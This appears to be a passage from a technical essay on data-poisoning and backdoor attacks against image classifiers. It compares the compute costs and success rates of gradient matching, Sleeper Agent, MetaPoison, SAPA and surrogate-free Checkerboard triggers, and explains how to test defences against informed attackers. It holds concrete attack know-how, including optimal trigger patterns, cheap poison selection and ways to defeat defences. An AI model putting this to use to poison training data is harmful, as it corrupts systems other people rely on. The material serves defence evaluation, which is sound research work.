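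The researcher would then try each set on victims trained normally, victims trained with D, and victims trained with a harmless change to the training settings. The harmless change is a control, so it should alter the victim about as much as D does but include nothing designed to stop poisons.

A suitable control depends on the defence. A filter could be compared with deleting the same number of images at random, differentially private training with ordinary training stopped early at the same accuracy, and adversarial training with training on images altered by random noise of the same size. Changing the number of epochs is the easiest control, and the difference between 25% and 45% in the EPIC tests shows that the number of epochs can matter.

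Suppose that poisons from an undefended surrogate of the right architecture succeed on 85% of normal victims, 35% of defended victims and 45% of control victims. Poisons from a defended surrogate succeed on 70% of defended victims. The defence then lowers success by 50 points in the static test, but by only 15 points when the attacker knows about it. Even without the defended surrogate, the control results would be a reason to doubt the static test, because a change not considered a defence lowered success by 40 points.

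If the defended surrogate had instead reached only 38%, and the control victims 82%, most of the protection would come from the defence. The researcher would still have to rule out hidden gradients, for example by loosening the bound.

The bottom row of the table covers an attacker who expects the defence but has the wrong architecture. None of the gradient-matching experiments discussed here tests defended victims whose architecture the attacker lacked, and the separate results cannot fill this gap. For Sleeper Agent, spectral signatures left 44% of the original success rate, and a move to MobileNet-V2 left 34%. If these proportions multiplied, the attack would succeed about 13% of the time on a MobileNet-V2 with spectral signatures. A reader who saw only that figure might give the defence too much credit, since the architecture would account for more of the fall. However, the proportions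 may not multiply, and training the surrogate with D might help less, or more, when its architecture is wrong.

With 100 targets, each success rate would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and using the same targets in every test would make the differences between rates more precise. A researcher who can add only one test to the usual static one should craft poisons on a surrogate that has the victim's architecture and was trained with the defence, even though this requires another defended training run. If those poisons succeed, the defence has failed against an informed attacker.

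## What extra computation buys

Each added surrogate, each retraining and each surrogate trained with the victim's defence requires a training run. Researchers with limited hardware often omit these steps, so readers need to know how much this reduces the attack's success and how much computation it saves.

A convenient unit is the epoch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Souri and colleagues, each surrogate trains for 40 epochs before crafting begins and for another 40 at every retraining. With S surrogates and T retrainings, one set of poisons therefore costs about

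$$40\cdot S\cdot(T+1)$$

epochs. This leaves out the crafting itself, but 250 steps on 500 images amount to only 2.5 passes through the dataset per surrogate. The table puts the cost beside the success rates on ResNet-18 victims, with gains measured from the first row:

| Surrogates (S) | Retrainings (T) | Epochs | Success rate | Gain (points) | Gain per 100 added epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
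| 1 | 0 | 40 | 63.49% | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 64.70% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 70.66% | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 160 | 74.81% | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 85.27% | 21.8 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 360 | 86.48% | 23.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 87.40% | 23.9 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 800 | 88.45% | 25.0 | 3.3 |

One surrogate with four retrainings gains the most per added epoch, about 14 points per 100 epochs. Its lead over four surrogates without retraining is uncertain, because the two gains have standard errors of about 5 and 6 points per 100 epochs. Quadrupling the computation from 200 to 800 epochs adds only 3 points.

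A surrogate trained on clean data does not depend on the target, so a tester who runs many cases can train it once and reuse it. Retraining depends on the poisons, so it must be repeated for each case. For n cases, S surrogates each retrained T times per case take 40·S·(1 + nT) epochs in total. With 24 cases, four surrogates without retraining take 160 epochs, while one surrogate with four retrainings per case takes 3,880. Training one 80-epoch victim per case takes 1,920. Ensembles therefore need much less computation than retraining in a large test, but every case then depends on the same few surrogates.

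### Epochs and hours

Souri and colleagues ran their main CIFAR-10 experiments on two RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. They describe four retrainings as significantly faster than eight, which is consistent with four taking 200 epochs and eight taking 360.

He and colleagues timed crafting with different numbers of surrogates, which allows a more exact check of the formula. They used Sleeper Agent combined with their own method, which adds very little computation. Crafting took 4,031 seconds with one surrogate, 8,130 with two, 16,254 with four and 30,889 with eight. The time grows nearly in proportion to S, as the formula predicts.

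The targeted attack, which starts from a trained surrogate and never retrains it, took only 157 seconds, compared with 4,031 for the backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent. If Sleeper Agent retrains four times for 40 epochs each, the extra time comes to about 24 seconds per epoch, so 157 seconds would equal six or seven epochs of training. If the targeted attack takes 250 steps on 500 images, or 2.5 passes over the training set, a crafting pass takes nearly three times as long as a training pass. Some extra time is expected because gradient matching has to differentiate a gradient. These rough estimates suggest that retraining accounts for almost all of Sleeper Agent's running time.

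### Gradient matching and MetaPoison

The original gradient-matching attack never retrains its surrogate. The attack takes 250 steps on 500 images in each of eight restarts, which amounts to 20 passes through CIFAR-10. If second derivatives triple the computation, this equals about 60 epochs of training, and training the surrogate adds 40. An attacker who can download a trained network needs only the computation for crafting.

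Cutting the crafting short is a poor way to save computation. Reducing the steps from 250 to 50 saves 16 passes but lowers success by 51 points. Even if each pass takes as much computation as three epochs, the last 200 steps add about one point per epoch, seven times the gain from retraining in Sleeper Agent. Simulated augmentation takes even less computation, and it did at least as well as seven extra surrogates, which would have needed 280 epochs of training before crafting started.

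For MetaPoison, Geiping and colleagues calculate a much larger bill. In each of 60 rounds, each of the 24 surrogates makes two look-ahead updates and one clean update. Doubling this to allow for working backwards through the look-ahead gives

$$3\times2\times60\times24=8{,}640$$

epochs. The staggered training before the first round adds 0 + 1 + … + 23 epochs. The paper prints this sum as 253 and the total as 8,893, but the sum is 276, so the total should be 8,916. That is about 90 times the estimate for gradient matching, which also succeeded more than twice as often on ResNet-18.

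The real difference may be smaller. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, excluding the clean updates and initial training, and compare this with 12,000 for feature collision. They report that 500 poisons take about six GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, or five if the attacker loads pretrained surrogates. The 276 epochs of initial training therefore take roughly an hour. At that speed, the other 8,640 epochs would take 31 hours instead of five. Both times are rounded, and the initial training may run less efficiently than the crafting, but the epoch count probably overstates MetaPoison's computation several times over.

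### The bill on ImageNet

The computation needed for gradient matching depends on the number of poisons, because the crafting steps don't use the clean images. With 250 steps and eight restarts, crafting is equivalent to two passes through ImageNet at a budget of 0.1%, or 20 passes through CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1%. Geiping and colleagues report that poisoning ImageNet takes less than four GPU-hours, starting from a public network. They estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days on the same hardware, at least 3,000 times as long. Nobody ran that attack, and the estimate relies on the count of 8,893 epochs, so it may be several times too high for the same reason.

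Dividing the estimate's 500 GPU-days by its 8,893 epochs gives about 1.35 GPU-hours per epoch of ordinary ResNet-18 training on ImageNet. Sleeper Agent's two retrainings take 80 epochs each, which adds about nine GPU-days. With retraining, an attack that would otherwise take a few hours needs more than 50 times as much compute, and its success rate rises from 22% to 44%.

For a researcher testing a defence, the increase is proportionally smaller because the total also includes training a victim. Each 80-epoch victim takes about 4.5 GPU-days to train, whether or not the attack uses retraining. Crafting the poisons and training one victim therefore takes a little under five GPU-days without retraining and about 14 with it. Leaving retraining out of a test on ImageNet saves around two thirds of the computation but may halve the strength of the attack.

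### When the defence makes training dearer

Suppose that a defence makes each epoch c times as expensive. An attacker who trains every surrogate with the defence then pays

$$40\cdot c\cdot S\cdot(T+1)$$

ordinary epochs. With a filter such as spectral signatures, which needs two training runs, c is about 2, and the standard Sleeper Agent attack goes from 200 epochs to 400.

The defence in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* takes more computation because its five crafting steps on about three quarters of each batch add 3.75 passes to every ordinary one. By this count of operations, c is at least 4.75, or about 12 if second derivatives triple the computation in a crafting pass. One surrogate with four retrainings would then take as much computation as 950 to 2,450 ordinary epochs. At 24 seconds per ordinary epoch, the attack with retraining, which that paper did not test, would take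 between five and 14 GPU-days for 20 cases. That is a lot of computation for a university group, but a determined attacker needs only one case, which would take between six and 16 hours.

A defence that adds computation to training does so for the owner as well as the attacker. If each epoch takes computation c, a victim trained for 80 epochs takes 80c, while an attacker with one surrogate and four retrainings needs 200c, which is 2.5 times as much whatever the value of c. An owner cannot rely on a defence's computational demands to keep attackers away, because anyone with enough computation for a few such training runs can also carry out the adaptive attack.

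### Spending on an unfamiliar architecture

The results in the first table apply to victims that share the surrogate's architecture and differ in their random seed. Retraining one network looks like the best use of extra computation on those victims, but the results are a poor guide to other architectures. A single ResNet-18 with four retrainings took 200 epochs and reached an average of 30.5% on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 victims. Four surrogates of mixed architectures, none of them the victim's and none retrained, took 160 epochs and reached 48.8%.

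The success of the targeted attack by Geiping and colleagues also depends on how the extra computation is used. Going from one ResNet-18 surrogate to four added 120 epochs of training but left the average success rate on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 at 22%. An ensemble of six surrogates that included both victim architectures took 80 more epochs to train than the four ResNet-18s and reached 36.5%.

There is good evidence that using more computation for retraining narrows the gap left by a new random seed, and weaker evidence that using it for extra copies does. Using it for a variety of other architectures also narrows the gap to an unfamiliar architecture, but it is still unknown whether retraining does. These comparisons assume that an epoch of MobileNet-V2 takes as much computation as an epoch of ResNet-18, which probably overstates the computation the mixed ensembles need.

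The missing experiment on retraining mixed ensembles is feasible. Based on the time He and colleagues measured for four surrogates, 100 runs would take about 19 GPU-days. Training two victims per run, one on poisons crafted with retraining and one on poisons crafted without it, would add four or five GPU-days.

### Optimising against the worst nearby network

The weight-shifting method of He and colleagues, called the Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack (SAPA), tries to get the benefit of an ensemble without paying for one. Its ideal objective is

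$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\Delta)+v\big)$$

where θ(Δ) are the weights after training on the poisons and v is a shift of length at most ρ.

Finding the worst shift exactly would need a search of its own, so the method uses a first-order approximation. Write a for the gradient of the attacker's loss at θ. For a short shift,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta+v)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+\langle a,v\rangle$$

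The right-hand side is largest when v points along a, which gives v̂ = ρa/‖a‖ and raises the loss by ρ‖a‖. (The general formula printed in the paper multiplies by a power of the gradient's length where it should divide by it.) Suppose one set of poisons gives a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, and another gives a loss of 0.3 and a gradient of length 2. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby losses are about 1.1 and 0.4. The attacker should prefer the second set, even though its loss on the surrogate itself is higher.

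When the attacker adds SAPA to targeted gradient matching, θ belongs to a clean surrogate that never changes, so the attacker can compute the shift once, before crafting. This adds about one gradient computation for one image. Using a fixed surrogate departs from the ideal objective, because the poisons do not affect the surrogate's weights and the attacker never compares how sharply the loss rises around networks trained on different poisons. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the procedure helps than that it helps for the stated reason.

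On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget, a bound of 16 and ResNet-18 victims, SAPA raised the success of gradient matching from 72.9% to 80.1%, a gain of about 1.5 standard errors. With a bound of 8, success rose from 35.4% to 48.4%, or about three standard errors. Sleeper Agent's success rose by 7 points at a bound of 16 and 18 points at a bound of 8. Targeted success stayed between 76% and 83% for values of the distance ρ from 0.01 to 0.2, but fell to 69.3% at 0.5, perhaps because the shifted network is then too far from any real one.

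#### Other architectures

He and colleagues made poisons on a ResNet-18 and tested them on other victims, including a vision transformer that started from pretrained weights:

| Victim | Gradient matching | With SAPA | Sleeper Agent | With SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.5% | 75.2% | 30.2% | 37.6% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 31.9% | 37.4% |
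| Vision transformer | 36.2% | 41.5% | 24.7% | 26.3% |

SAPA did better in every comparison and needed almost no extra computation. The table gives no standard errors. If they are similar to those in the main experiments, most of the individual gains are too small to distinguish from noise, and SAPA's consistent advantage is stronger evidence than the individual gains.

SAPA raises success on unfamiliar victims by about as much as on ResNet-18, or less, so the transfer gap hardly changes. For targeted poisons, the gap to VGG11 is 30 points without SAPA and 33 with it. For the backdoor, it is 60 points either way. SAPA strengthens the attack but does not replace surrogates of other architectures. The mixed ensemble in the earlier Sleeper Agent experiments raised success on VGG11 by 23 points.

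Another table in the paper lists 94.3% for SAPA with Sleeper Agent on VGG11. The paper states that all its poisons come from ResNet-18 surrogates, but this entry probably comes from poisons made on a VGG11, because the transfer test gave only 37.4%. If so, using the wrong surrogate lowers the attack's success rate by 54 points without SAPA and 57 with it.

#### Other training settings

The method also helped when the victim's owner changed the training procedure. Targeted success rose from 80.2% to 85.4% when the victim used Adam, and from 58.4% to 65.5% when it used mixup. With sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights surrounded by low loss, it rose from 74.3% to 80.7%. The corresponding backdoor gains were 5 to 7 points. For accuracy-degrading poisons, adversarially trained victims reached 82.0% accuracy on ordinary error-minimising poisons and 73.2% on the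 SAPA version.

These victims trained for 160 epochs, four times as long as in the original gradient-matching experiments. He and colleagues found that longer training slightly weakened targeted poisons, which they say is why their baseline is below the published 90%. In the EPIC tests, longer training strengthened the poisons. The effect of training length evidently depends on other settings, so a tester cannot correct for it by assuming that longer training always strengthens or always weakens poisons.

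#### Against ensembles and resets

He and colleagues compared SAPA with attacks that use more surrogates or more random restarts of the surrogate's weights. SAPA succeeded more often when the numbers of surrogates and restarts were small. Larger numbers brought the other attacks to a similar level, but at a much greater cost in time. The researchers then combined the approaches:

| SAPA with | Targeted success | Seconds | Backdoor success | Seconds |
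|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 80.0% | 157 | 97.1% | 4,031 |
| Two surrogates | 83.5% | 319 | 98.2% | 8,130 |
| Four surrogates | 86.3% | 748 | 98.9% | 16,254 |
| Eight surrogates | 87.1% | 1,563 | 100% | 30,889 |
| One surrogate, eight initialisations | 86.2% | 1,380 | 99.3% | 32,460 |

Using eight surrogates improved the targeted attack by 7 points but took ten times the computation, while SAPA itself had added about as much with almost no extra computation. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first four surrogates. The backdoor attack had little room to improve. All the starting rates match the ResNet-18 results, so the table appears to cover only victims with the surrogate's architecture, where extra surrogates add the least beyond what SAPA provides. A comparison on VGG11 or a vision transformer would test the ensemble's value more fairly.

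### Attacks that train no surrogate

An attacker who accepts a less restrictive goal may not need this computation. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a clean-label backdoor from a fixed pattern that they derive mathematically. The attacker adds the pattern faintly to some training images of the chosen class and later adds it to any image they want the network to misclassify.

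They look for the pattern that stands out most from the natural variation between images. Measuring that variation would require data, so they assume only that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. If the pattern has a value gᵢ between −1 and 1 at each pixel, the objective becomes

$$\max_{g}\ \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

where the first sum covers horizontal and vertical neighbours, and λ and β are positive constants. A squared difference is at most 4, when two neighbours have opposite extreme values, and a squared pixel value is at most 1. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches every one of these limits at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants.

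With 20 altered CIFAR-10 images, or 0.04% of the training set, and a perturbation bound of 10, this pattern made ResNet-18 assign the attacker's label to 95.72% of triggered images. Random noise of the same strength reached 0.64%. Making the poisons took less than a tenth of a second, whereas most of the attacks that optimise their poisons took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

The same 20 images worked on several architectures. Success was 92.13% on VGG16, 89.09% on MobileNetV3 and 98.83% on DenseNet-121, but only 50.23% and 35.77% on two transformers trained from scratch. The attack used no surrogate, so surrogate mismatch cannot explain the drop on transformers. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, and the two transformers were also the least accurate networks on clean images. A similar difficulty may explain part of the drop on transformers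 in attacks that do use surrogates.

*Checkerboard* also lists a success rate of 0.70% for the older Sleeper Agent attack on CIFAR-10, but with only 20 poisons and a bound of 10. In its own tests, Sleeper Agent reached 24.71% with 50 poisons at a bound of 16, and 55.75% with 500 poisons at a bound of 10. It also has a harder task, because its trigger never appears in the training data.

An attacker can also use extra computation to choose which images to poison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, study attacks that stamp a visible trigger on a few images and change their labels. Their method uses a public pretrained network to describe each candidate image, sorts the candidates into as many groups as there are poisons, and picks the image nearest the centre of each group. This helps the attacker avoid poisoning several nearly identical images.

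With 20 CIFAR-10 images and a small patch as the trigger, this raised success from 81.22% for random selection to 98.32%. Choosing the images took 21 seconds, while three methods that train a network for the task took between 354 and 3,542 seconds and did less well. The poisons also worked on other victims, succeeding about 97% of the time on MobileNetV3, 99% on DenseNet-121 and 90% on a transformer. The attacker still benefits from a large training run, but one that somebody else has already done. Since random selection already works well, most of the success comes from relabelling, which an inspector who checks labels could notice.

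Both attacks avoid the extra computation by putting the trigger in the training images, but neither can make a network mislabel one unaltered photograph. Among the attacks described here that succeed against networks trained from scratch, every one that can do this, or that keeps the trigger out of the training set, still depends on surrogates.

The fixed checkerboard pattern takes so little computation that any test of a backdoor defence can include it, but a defence that stops it may not stop optimised poisons. Blurring the images slightly more than the mildest setting reduced the checkerboard's success on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, because blurring averages neighbouring pixels and the pattern consists entirely of differences between them. A coarser checkerboard, with five times as many poisons, restored success to 51–71%.
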